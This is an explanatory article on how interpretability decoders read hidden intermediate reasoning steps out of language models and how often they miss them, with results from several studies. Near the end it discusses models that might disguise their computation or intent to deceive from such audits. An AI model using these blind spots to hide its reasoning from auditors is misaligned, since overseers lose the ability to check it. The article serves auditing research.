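# False negatives when internal decoding finds no hidden intermediate step

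## How a hidden intermediate step is read out of a language model

A large language model can answer a question that requires several steps of reasoning without writing any of them down. Any steps it does take happen in the numbers it computes between reading the question and producing the first word of its answer. Interpretability researchers have built tools that translate those numbers into words, and auditors can use them to check whether a model has worked something out without disclosing it. When a tool finds nothing, either the model had no hidden step or the tool missed it, which is a false negative. The two cases look the same to the person running the tool.

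An intermediate step, in this sense, is a value or conclusion that the model computes on the way to its answer and does not write down. A decoder is any method that turns a model's internal numbers into something a person can read. (Engineers also use "decoder" for a type of language model, which is an unrelated sense of the word.)

People usually check a model's reasoning by reading what it writes, but this fails when the writing is unrelated to the computation. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied an extreme case, in which the only text between a question and the slot for its answer was a row of meaningless dots. Adding the dots raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a large open-weights model, from 54% to about 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" A simple decoder could often recover the unwritten age from the model's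 internal numbers at the dots.

### A question with two hops

Take the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The right next word is "8". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use it as an example of a question with an unspoken middle. To answer it by reasoning, a model has to get from the description to the animal (spider) and then from the animal to its number of legs (8). Researchers call each of these moves a hop, and they call the entity that joins them, here "spider", the bridge entity. In the notation of functions:

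legs(spinner(webs)) = legs(spider) = 8

Gurnee and colleagues found a representation of "spider" in the model's middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with the representation of "ant", the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6", the number of legs an ant has. This is fairly good evidence that the model uses "spider" as an intermediate step on this prompt, so a decoder that doesn't find "spider" here has missed something.

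### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of at least tens of thousands of entries. At each token's position, the model keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, called the residual stream. The largest version of GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, used 1,600 numbers per position.

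The model then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the residual stream and adds it back in. Part of each layer, called attention, copies information between positions, but only from earlier ones to later ones. The vector at one layer and one position is an activation, written h below. In the first layer, h encodes little more than the token at that position, and by the last layer it holds what the model needs to predict the next token.

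To make the prediction, the model rescales the final vector to a standard size (norm) and multiplies it by the output matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product is a list of scores, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p = softmax(W_U norm(h_final))

In the spider sentence this happens at the last position, on the word "is", where "8" should rank first. The description of the animal is complete only at "webs". Information never flows from later words to earlier ones, so the vectors at "The number of legs" cannot contain the spider. The natural places to look for it are the middle layers at "webs" and "is".

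### Decoders that produce words

The output matrix already translates one vector per position into words. The simplest decoder, the logit lens, which goes back to a blog post of 2020, applies the same translation too early. It takes the activation h_ℓ from some intermediate layer ℓ and treats it as if it were the final one:

logit lens: softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

The output is a ranking of the whole vocabulary for that layer and position. This method may work because each layer only adds to a running total, so a direction that stands for "spider" in the final vector may already stand for something like "spider" in a middle layer. This isn't guaranteed, because the model may rotate, shift or stretch its representations from one layer to the next, according to the documentation of the *Tuned Lens* software.

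Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, therefore added a learned correction for each layer, a matrix A_ℓ and an offset b_ℓ:

tuned lens: softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Training the tuned lens changes only the correction and leaves the model as it is. The procedure adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's own final prediction, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). On the spider sentence, training at the word "is" therefore rewards the tuned lens for producing "8" at as early a layer as possible, and not for producing "spider".

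The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, starts from cause and effect. Suppose someone nudges the activation at layer ℓ and position t by a tiny amount. The nudge travels up through the remaining layers and changes the final vector at position t and at every later position t'. For small nudges the change is proportional to the nudge, and the matrix that gives the proportions is the Jacobian, ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_ℓ,t. On any single prompt this matrix mixes up two things, the model's general readiness to say a word and whatever it happens to be doing with that word in that prompt. To isolate the general readiness, Gurnee and colleagues average over positions and over a thousand ordinary text passages of 128 tokens each:

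J_ℓ = average over t, t' ≥ t and passages of ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_ℓ,t

J-lens: softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The result is one square matrix, J_ℓ, for each layer ℓ, which stands in for all the layers above it. A high score for "spider" means that the activation tends, across many contexts, to make the model output "spider" now or later. If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, the formula would reduce to the logit lens.

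Each row of the product W_U J_ℓ is a direction in the residual stream that belongs to one token, so an auditor can also skip the ranking and measure how strongly an activation points along the "spider" direction alone. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" for the part of an activation that can be built by adding a small number of these directions (usually no more than 25) with positive weights. They report that this part accounts for no more than a tenth of the variance in the activations at any layer. All three lenses can return only tokens from the vocabulary.

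### Decoders that use a second prompt or a set of labels

Patchscopes, which Brauer and colleagues describe as a generalisation of the logit lens, uses the model itself to put an activation into words. The researcher copies an activation from the run under study into a second run, on a separate prompt designed to make the model describe whatever is at that position. If the activation from the word "webs" encodes the concept of a spider, the second run should produce "spider" or some description of one. The output can be a phrase or a sentence rather than a single token. The output also depends on the wording of the second prompt and on the model's ability to interpret an activation outside its usual place.

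A trained probe is a small classifier. The researcher collects activations from many prompts, labels each one (spider or not spider, say), and fits a simple function that predicts the label from the activation. The probe does not need the output matrix, so it can in principle detect information the model stores in a format far removed from words. According to a course chapter from the Bau Lab, probes have two drawbacks. Somebody has to choose the labels in advance, and a probe that predicts them well may not reflect what the model uses for its task.

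Gurnee and colleagues built a particularly simple kind of probe for bridge entities. For each entity they collected prompts that imply it through different clues and ask different questions about it, and averaged the activations. From that average they subtracted the average over all the entities in the set:

probe(spider) = mean activation over spider prompts − mean activation over all entities

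Varying the clues and questions matters because if every spider prompt mentioned webs and asked about legs, the difference might just as well be a detector for webs or for the number eight.

### What a search consists of

A decoder by itself does not settle whether a step is present. Somebody has to decide where to point it and what to accept as a find. A search has four parts:

- a decoder
- a range of layers and positions
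- a list of target words
- a rank threshold, meaning how high in the decoded ranking a target has to come

Gurnee and colleagues specified all four when they compared the lenses. They chose prompts whose intermediate is a known single token, read one position per prompt at every layer they sampled, and counted a success if the target was among the top k tokens at any of those layers, for varying k. Brauer and colleagues searched without a list of targets. They applied the logit lens at every layer and every filler position, subtracted the average across examples to remove formatting noise, and gave the fifty highest-scoring tokens to another language model to guess the intermediate value. This is closer to an auditor's position, because an auditor usually does not know what the hidden step would be.

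The choice of which layers to inspect makes a large difference. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and used the J-lens to track three numbers across the layers, with depth scaled from 0 at the bottom of the model to 100 at the top. The readings separate around layer 71. The number 21 reaches the top rank first, 42 follows about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, reaches it only in the final layers. Someone who inspected only the last few layers would have found the answer but could easily have missed both intermediate steps.

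Searching every position and layer and accepting low ranks misses fewer intermediate steps but produces more false positives. The spider sentence has eleven words. If each is one token and the search covers 25 layers, there are 275 rankings to inspect. With a vocabulary of 50,000, an irrelevant word has a 10/50,000 chance of landing in the top 10 of a random ranking. If the 275 rankings were independent, it would appear in the top 10 of at least one about 5% of the time, and in the top 100 of at least one about 42% of the time. Real rankings are neither random nor independent, so these numbers are only a guide, but a threshold loose enough to detect every faint trace of "spider" will also detect many other animals.

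A null result is a search that finds nothing, and it holds only for the specific choice of all four parts. For example, a search might find that the word "spider" did not reach the top ten of the logit lens at the position of "is" in any layer from 20 to 30. That does not establish the much stronger claim that the model did not think of a spider.

### An early measurement of the bridge entity

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, made an early large-scale attempt to measure whether models recall the bridge entity. They assembled 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They read the activation at the last token of the description ("the singer of 'Superstition'") with the logit lens and recorded the log-probability of the first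 token of the entity's name:

recall score = log of the probability that softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ)) gives to the first token of "Stevie Wonder"

A raw score of this kind is hard to interpret, so they compared pairs of prompts. If the model works out who the singer is, the score for Stevie Wonder should be higher after "the singer of 'Superstition'" than after "the singer of 'Thriller'". In LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta, the score was higher in 71% of cases for the model with 7 billion parameters, 72% for 13 billion and 78% for 70 billion, each at its best layer. Chance would give 50%. Some types of question had higher rates, such as 92% to 100% when the bridge entity was a country described by its national anthem.

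Yang and colleagues counted any rise in the score as a success, however small, so these percentages are not detection rates. A prompt could count as a success even with Stevie Wonder thousands of places down the ranking. An auditor looking for the name near the top would have found it less often.

They also tested whether the models use the entity after recalling it. They nudged the activation in the direction that raises the recall score and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those it makes for the plain prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer, this happened in 64%, 65% and 61% of cases for the three model sizes, where chance was again 50%. Bigger models did better at the first hop but not at the second. Yang and colleagues thought their figures might understate the models' ability, because they tested one layer at a time, followed only one possible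 route to the answer and scored only the first token of each name.

### What models can do without writing anything down

Whether this matters for auditing depends on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out. For a while, it seemed that models could do little. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni and colleagues trained models including GPT-4o on invented facts, so that no model could have memorised the combined answer. The models could not combine two invented facts, but they sometimes succeeded when one of the facts was real.

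When questions use real facts, a model can always take a shortcut, such as a memorised link between the first entity and the answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues tried to exclude such shortcuts in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* Greenblatt built a set of real-fact questions with the same concern in mind for *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), where "CoT" means chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A typical question is which element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The two facts are largely unrelated, and always guessing the most common answer scores below 5%.

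GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right and 3.9% of the three-hop ones. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. The figures for the two newer models come from prompts that count from 1 to 300 after the question, filler that works much like Brauer and colleagues' dots. Without the counting, Gemini 3 Pro got 46% and 18%. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's written reasoning directly and used a workaround to suppress it, so there is a small possibility that the model sometimes used hidden written reasoning and that its scores are too high.

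By September 2026, the four-hop limit no longer held. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026), Subramani gave 24 prompts to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, told them to answer immediately, and confirmed that the API reported zero reasoning tokens for every sample. One group of prompts starts from a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor. The model must count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. The prompts identify the city in different ways, and each row of the table adds something more to work out.

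| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani's rough summary is four to five hops for Astra, with some fairly rare facts, compared with two to three for Sol. The test was informal, with 20 to 50 samples per prompt and no error bars, but the gap between the models is too wide for sampling noise to explain.

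*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) gives a broader estimate that supports the same conclusion. It estimates the longest task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete half the time without written reasoning. This time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, but the estimate depends heavily on assumed scores. Because the available tests were almost too easy to measure Astra's limit, the estimate includes ten hypothetical harder tests and assumes Astra would score zero on them. Without these tests, the central estimate is 2.5 hours, with no useful upper limit. One commenter thought the zeros were unreasonable and would say only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes.

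The architecture may be part of the explanation. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, in which the model runs through some of its layers more than once before producing a token. OpenAI researchers objected that the original report had caused undue alarm. Subramani suspects that looping helps with hidden reasoning because it gives the model several chances to look up a fact stored in its early layers. Looping would also complicate the search for a hidden step, because the same layer produces a different activation on each pass. A report of a null result therefore has to specify which passes were searched as well as which layers.

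## What counts as a miss, and how often known steps are missed

A logit-lens search of the spider sentence might cover every layer and still not turn up "spider". Whether that is a miss depends on what somebody means by saying that the model had a hidden step. They could be making any of four claims:

- **Present:** the activations contain the information that the animal is a spider.
- **Readable:** the information has a form that this particular decoder can turn into the word "spider".
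- **Used:** later parts of the model take the information in and compute with it.
- **Needed:** without it, the model would not have answered "8".

A null result is direct evidence only about readability. It can be right about that and wrong about the rest. Here are four things the model could be doing while the lens finds nothing:

| What the model does | Present | Used | Needed | False negative? |
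|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out "spider" in a format the lens cannot read, and gets "8" from it | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Does the same, but also has a memorised link from web-spinning to "8" that would have been enough | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Activates "spider" by association with webs, but gets "8" only from the memorised link | yes | no | no | no |
| Gets "8" from the memorised link and never represents a spider | no | no | no | no |

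A false negative is a null result when the model did compute and use the step, so the "Used" column determines whether a null result counts as one. The third row is not a false negative, because the representation the lens missed played no part in the answer. In the second row, an experimenter who deletes the spider representation will still get "8" and may wrongly conclude that there was no step.

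Presence is a nearly empty claim. The input to a deterministic model fixes all of its activations, so they cannot hold information that was absent from the input, as *Before the Choice* (2026) points out. In that sense, "spider" is present as soon as the model has read "the animal that spins webs". A powerful enough classifier could recover the phrase from the activations and work out the animal, but then the classifier, not the model, would have made the hop.

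Researchers usually keep the probe simple, because a complicated one risks detecting an intermediate step that isn't there. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a long-running dispute over this practice, in which one side objects that a restricted probe may miss information that is present but hard to extract. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says a low probe score can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough to find it.

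Probes can also miss information that a model uses, or find information where the model no longer uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the activations at the objects' positions changed the model's count, but probes recovered little about the count there, so anyone relying on probes alone would have missed it. In the final layer, the probes read the count easily at those positions, but patching no longer had any effect.

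The same gap appears when a language model answers incorrectly. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model had picked the wrong value from several competing candidates. In one setting, a linear probe on the final layer still recovered the right value in 73.9% of those trials, about 37 times the chance rate. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) therefore recommends linking decoded information to later states or behaviour before concluding that it plays a role.

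### Knowing the step by other means

Researchers can count false negatives only when they have some reason, independent of the decoder, to think that the model computed the hidden step and used it. They have several such reasons, of varying strength.

The surest way to know that a model uses an intermediate step is to build the step in. *Tracr* (2023) describes transformers compiled from written programs, so whoever wrote the program knows every intermediate value. However, compiled models are not very realistic. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained simple networks to follow a chosen circuit, and ruled out shortcuts by stopping anything outside the circuit from affecting the output. These networks are small, so a decoder's score on them may be a poor guide to how well it works on a frontier model.

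With a model that somebody else has trained, researchers have to rely on their choice of questions. If a question requires the intermediate step "spider", the model answers "8" and the obvious shortcuts fail to produce that answer, then the model probably used the step, though nobody can list every shortcut. Interventions, such as Gurnee and colleagues' swap of "spider" for "ant", give much stronger evidence. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that loop through their layers, pairs its logit-lens readings with interventions because a high reading shows that an activation lines up with a value, not that the model uses it.

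The model's own written reasoning is another possible standard. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) checks whether the bridge entity decoded from the hidden states matches the one the model names when it reasons in writing. This standard is weaker because a model may take a different route when it writes. Brauer and colleagues found some sign of this when DeepSeek V3 solved equations. With only dots, the hidden values appeared in the same order of depth as when the model answered immediately, but when it wrote its reasoning, each value appeared just before the place where the model wrote it.

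Worked solutions can also provide the targets. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) studies models trained to reason in vectors instead of words. One of its problems has the solution 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. The search succeeds only if all the steps appear among the top decoded tokens, with the inputs of each step in earlier positions than its result. The paper then repeats the search with solutions from other problems of the same length. If the search finds those about as often, the threshold is too loose. The model may also have solved the problem in a different way from the worked solution.

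### Hidden values behind rows of dots

Brauer and colleagues measured how often a decoder recovers known steps in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They used four tasks, each with a row of dots or some other empty filler between the question and the answer:

- **One-fact addition**, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, where the hidden value is 35.
- **Two-fact addition**, such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, where the hidden values are 74 and 6.
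- **Letter position**, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana, where the hidden value is the city's name.
- **A system of equations** with nonsense variable names, where the model has to compute every hidden value from numbers in the prompt.

Memorisation is unlikely in the addition tasks and almost impossible in the equations. Replacing the activations at one question's filler positions with those from another question also pushed the model's answer towards the other question's answer, so the model does use those activations.

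The decoding pipeline has four stages:

1. Run the model and save the residual stream at every layer and every filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens to the second half of the layers, where its readings are more reliable. From each token's probability, subtract its average over all the questions in the set. Keep the top 30 tokens at each layer and position.
3. Add up each token's scores across all layers and positions, and keep the 50 highest.
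4. Show the list to a judge (Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6) and ask what the model was thinking about. The judge sees neither the question nor the answer.

The first column of figures below gives the share of questions in which the hidden value was among the top two tokens of the list, with no judge. The other two columns give the share in which it was among the judge's top two guesses. For two-fact addition, both hidden values had to be in the top two.

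| Task and model | No judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Two-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 51.1% | 82.3% |
| Two-fact addition, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Letter position, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter position, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 83.9% | 90.2% |
| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

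The pipeline therefore missed between 15% and 65% of the hidden values without a judge, and between 6% and 18% with the better judge. Training a model to reason in writing does not seem to increase the miss rate. On Kimi K2.5, a later model trained this way, the pipeline found both values in two-fact addition 80.6% of the time without a judge.

The worst recovery figure, 35% on DeepSeek V3's two-fact questions, depends heavily on the threshold. It rises to 76.5% if both hidden values only have to be among the top ten numbers. Often a value is missed only because another number from the same calculation has taken one of the top two places. Among the misses, 98.4% had either the sum or a number that differed from a hidden value by at most one near the top of the list, compared with 11% expected by chance. However, the sum tells an auditor nothing new, because it is the answer the model is about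 to print. The same is true of the number given in the question, which is most often what displaces the hidden value in one-fact addition.

Recovery varies just as much within a single calculation. In one of the equation problems, the chain runs from 50 to 100 (double it), to 79 (subtract 21), to 158 (double again) and to 129 (subtract 29). The headline figure of 82% is for the value in 79's place, the only hidden step with a variable name. With the same top-two threshold, the pipeline recovered the value in 158's place 61% of the time and the value in 100's place 11% of the time. Some of the misses in 100's place may not be decoder errors, since the model could get from 50 to 79 without ever forming 100 as a separate number.

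Switching lenses would not have helped much. Brauer and colleagues fitted a Jacobian lens to DeepSeek V3 and compared it with the logit lens on two-fact addition. Both lenses had the same best layer and position for the two hidden values and the sum, and their accuracies differed by at most two points.

### What the judge contributes

The judge raises recovery on DeepSeek V3's two-fact questions from 35% to 82%. Because the judge is a language model, this gain might come from guessing what sort of numbers people ask about. To test this, Brauer and colleagues gave the judge the token list from a different question of the same type and scored its guess against the original question. Recovery fell to around 1% or less on most tasks, so the judge's success depends on the particular list it is given.

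Two further controls looked at which parts of the list it needs:

| What Sonnet receives (two-fact addition) | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| The full list | 82.3% | 90.0% |
| Only the numbers | 36.4% | 73.1% |
| The full list, with random numbers in place of the two hidden values | 39.2% | 28.2% |

Given only the numbers, the judge does no better than reading off the top two. The words in the list, which include full and partial names of chemical elements, help it choose between the numbers. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge selects from candidates already in the list and does not generate its own.

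The last row of the table suggests that this account is incomplete. With the two hidden values removed from the list, Sonnet still names both 39% of the time on DeepSeek V3, presumably by inferring 74 and 6 from "tungsten" and "carbon". But DeepSeek V3 may simply have carried those names forward from the question to the filler positions. In that case Sonnet retrieved the numbers itself, and its correct guess is no evidence that DeepSeek V3 did. Some of the 82% may be correct guesses of this kind. The equations are the cleanest test in this respect, because Sonnet can't infer the values from nonsense variable names, and there it adds almost nothing to the 82% that the top two tokens already give.

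### Why only correct answers count

These rates cover only questions that the model answered correctly. When an answer is wrong, the model may never have computed the hidden value, and in that case failing to find it is not a miss. For example, DeepSeek V3 answered 244 of 1,000 two-fact questions correctly when given a row of ten dots, so the figures for that condition describe only those 244.

On two-fact addition, the pipeline found both hidden values more often when DeepSeek V3 was wrong (55%) than when it was right (34%). The sum was in the top two for 22% of the correct answers and only 2% of the wrong ones. When it answered wrongly, the model had apparently looked up both facts but failed to add them, which left more room for the facts at the top of the list. On questions about capitals, recovery was instead lower for wrong answers than for correct ones (48% versus 58% on DeepSeek V3,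 and 42% versus 58% on Kimi K2), probably because the models sometimes never retrieved the city.

### Small models trained on invented facts

A decoder can do much better when the researcher controls what the model learns. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on a world of 500 invented people and 20 relations such as "instructor" and "advisor". A four-hop question might be "Who is the instructor of the teacher of the advisor of the instructor of Jennifer?" After training on two million four-hop questions, the model answered essentially all of the held-out questions. For two-hop questions, 20,000 training examples were enough. The model could not have memorised the test answers, since the test questions were new combinations.

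Yao and colleagues then trained a separate linear probe for each hop at every layer and every token. Each probe had to choose among 100 people, so guessing would give 1% accuracy. The probes consistently recovered all four people in the chain, the last of whom is the answer, only at the last token, a space after "Answer:". Their accuracy was low at the other positions. A search confined to "Jennifer", or to any of the words after it, would have returned a null result even though the model answers every question correctly.

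Yao and colleagues used patching to confirm that the model uses these people in order. They replaced the activation at the last token with one from a question in which only one person in the chain was different. Changing the first person mattered most in layer 1, changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later people mattered in higher layers. In a smaller version of the task, a three-layer model answered 38% of four-hop questions correctly, while a five-layer model answered 95%. This evidence makes it very likely that the model takes the steps one at a time, so the probes were probably finding them.

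This is a best case, though, because Yao and colleagues trained the probes on about 2,400 questions with the right people labelled, every person's name was a single token, and the model had nothing else to learn. An auditor who needs a decoder to find the hidden steps would not have labels for them.

### Bridge entities in earlier language models

The first measurements on ordinary language models gave much higher miss rates. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 two-hop questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They threw out questions the model could still answer with part of the question missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". For each model, they then sampled between 172 and 656 questions where it got both the full question and the first hop right.

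To look for John Lennon they used Patchscopes. They took the activation at the end of the first hop ("Imagine") from every layer, inserted it at every layer of a second prompt, sampled three descriptions each time, and counted a success if any of them named the bridge entity. This is a generous search. Even so, it found no bridge entity in a large share of the questions that the models had answered correctly:

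| Model | No bridge entity found | Answer not found at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 44% | 27% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 51% | 29% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 54% | 26% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 37% | 14% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 25% | 20% |
| Pythia 12B | 27% | 23% |

The left-hand column includes both questions where Patchscopes missed John Lennon and questions where the model may have reached Yoko Ono without him, by a shortcut that the filter didn't catch. The right-hand column helps to separate the two by showing how often the same decoder failed to find the answer at the last token of the question, where the model began to give its answer. At least the beginning of the answer must have been present there, so nearly all of these failures are false negatives. Biran and colleagues attribute them to the approximations involved in decoding.

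If Patchscopes misses bridge entities as often as it misses answers, it would find 73% of the bridge entities present in LLaMA 2 7B. It found one in 56% of the questions, so one would have been present in about 77%. The 44% of questions with null results would then be roughly half misses and half real absences. The assumption is shaky, because bridge entities and answers sit at different positions and in different layers, but it gives a rough idea of how many of the null results could be decoder misses.

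Biran and colleagues also looked at questions that the models got wrong despite getting both facts right when asked about them separately. Patchscopes found the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of these, which is another case of a readable step that doesn't lead to the right answer. They attributed the errors to the model resolving the first hop too late, when the remaining layers no longer held the knowledge needed for the second.

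They tested this by back-patching, which means recording an activation from a later layer, inserting it into an earlier layer at the same position, and running the model from there. This in effect gives the model more layers to work with. Patching at the end of the first hop repaired between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model, when the best layers were chosen for each question. A model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs, so some of the repairs may be luck, but the result fits the idea that the activations contained useful information that the model could no longer use.

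### Why an unknown task is harder

A decoder will probably do worse on an unknown task than most of these figures suggest, partly because the researchers knew what they were looking for and an auditor usually doesn't. Brauer and colleagues' no-judge scores rank a hidden number only against other numbers, and a hidden name only against other words. Telling the judge to expect a city raised its recovery of city names by up to 13 points.

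The pipeline also needs many questions of the same form, because it subtracts an average over them. An auditor with a single worrying transcript has nothing to average over. Without the subtraction, Sonnet's recovery on DeepSeek V3's two-fact questions with ten filler dots falls from 82% to 74%. When the filler is counting, however, the subtraction can do harm because it removes numbers that belong to the calculation.

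The dots also give the model extra positions for its computation, and most questions an auditor cares about will not include them. When DeepSeek V3 answered two-fact questions with no filler, the sum was easy to decode, but the two hidden values showed up more weakly and without a clear separation.

The tasks also have short, nameable steps, and the models had no reason to hide them. Brauer and colleagues limit their claims to such conditions. They expect that a goal or an intent to deceive would be harder to decode than a number, and they leave open whether their method would work on a model that had learned to disguise its computation.

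Some biases run in the other direction. The top-two threshold is strict, and the null results of Biran and colleagues include some questions with no bridge entity to find. But even a carefully measured miss rate may not carry over from one model to another. On two-fact addition, the no-judge miss rate was about a quarter of the pairs for Kimi K2 and nearly two thirds for DeepSeek V3.

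## Misses caused by reading activations as vocabulary words

Even when a hidden step has an ordinary one-word name, a lens may not show it. Gurnee and colleagues applied all three lenses to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a two-hop question with "Mars" as the bridge entity and "red" as the answer. They recorded the top word at each layer, again with depth scaled from 0 to 100:

- The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".
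- The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".
- The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards, with "Mars" further down its ranking at some layers.

An auditor who had only the tuned lens's top words could easily conclude that the model went straight from the question to "red".

### Why the logit lens returns noise

A middle layer could represent Mars strongly without raising the logit lens's score for "Mars" if it represents Mars in a direction at right angles to the one the final layer uses for the word.

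Something close to this seems to happen in Sonnet 4.5. Around layer 38, the J-lens and logit lens directions for the same word are almost perpendicular. Over roughly the next 20 layers, their cosine similarity rises from near zero to about 0.7, where 1 would mean that they point the same way. The logit lens starts to give useful hidden steps around layer 62. In the last few layers, all three lenses agree because the model has little computation left.

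The logit lens works much better on some models than on others. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises what Belrose and colleagues found when they developed the tuned lens. The logit lens fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT, and it favours some tokens whatever the input. The pattern of variation in activations also differs more between layers that are further apart. A null result from the logit lens therefore means very little until someone has shown that it can find known steps in the model under study.

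### Why the tuned lens returns the answer

The tuned lens corrects for the change of coordinates, but it learns to predict the next token, not the hidden step. At "webs" in the spider sentence, the next token is "is", so an auditor learns nothing from it about the animal or its legs.

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited, explains why the J-lens does better here. A fitted predictor estimates what the model will probably represent in its last layer, given what it represents now. If "spider" in the middle layers often comes before "8" in the last one, a good predictor will turn "spider" into "8". The Jacobian instead measures the effect of a tiny increase in the "spider" part of the activation. Such a small change doesn't set off the later computation that gets the number of legs from "spider", so its main effect is to make the word "spider" itself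 more likely.

This argument is only approximate. On a prompt about legs, a tiny increase in "spider" may well raise the score for "8" too. Averaging over a thousand unrelated passages should remove most of that effect, since few of them are about how many legs something has.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that the matrix in the tuned lens's correction does almost nothing in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. When they removed the offset, the readings became nearly identical to those of the logit lens. The offset is the same for every input, so the tuned lens's advantage in these layers comes from favoring tokens that are generally likely, not from decoding the particular activation better.

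### The lenses compared on known steps

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses by running their top-k search on six sets of prompts, reading one position per prompt. Each hidden step was a single token that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. They plotted the share of steps found, called pass@k, against the logarithm of k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the step first scores 1. If k ran from 1 to 1,000, a lens that always ranked the step tenth would score 2/3, and one that always ranked it hundredth would score 1/3. Because near misses get partial credit, the score isn't a detection rate at any particular threshold.

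The J-lens did best on all six sets, and the tuned lens came last. Except for the arithmetic, the example prompts below come from *R-lens*, an Alignment Forum post that built a similar collection for its own tests.

| Prompt set | Example | Hidden step | J-lens lead over logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop facts | "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" | Mars | modest |
| Association | a woman can't buy groceries without strangers filming her | fame | modest |
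| Multilingual | "lo opuesto de 'grande' es" (Spanish for "the opposite of 'big' is") | small | substantial |
| Order of operations | arithmetic in several stages | a partial result | substantial |
| Poetry | the first line of a couplet, ending in "fog" | dog | substantial |
| Misspelling | "our favorite resturant" | restaurant | substantial |

The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on the association and poetry sets. The next token at the chosen position was a full stop in the association set and a line break in the poetry set. A decoder trained to predict the next token will produce that full stop or line break, even if the model is representing fame or planning to rhyme with "dog".

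Gurnee and colleagues also compared how well the lenses predict the model's next token, and the order was reversed. The tuned lens did best, as its training would suggest, and the J-lens did worst, below even the logit lens in most layers. Next-token accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing a lens to find hidden steps.

They also deleted each lens's direction for the hidden step from the activations. On the two-hop prompts, deleting the J-lens direction changed the model's output distribution about twice as much as deleting either of the other lenses' directions. The J-lens directions therefore seem closer to the ones the model computes with.

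### When a better lens makes little difference

Brauer and colleagues' results on DeepSeek V3 are harder to fit into this ranking. A J-lens came within two points of the logit lens on their addition questions, whereas Gurnee and colleagues saw a substantial gap on arithmetic.

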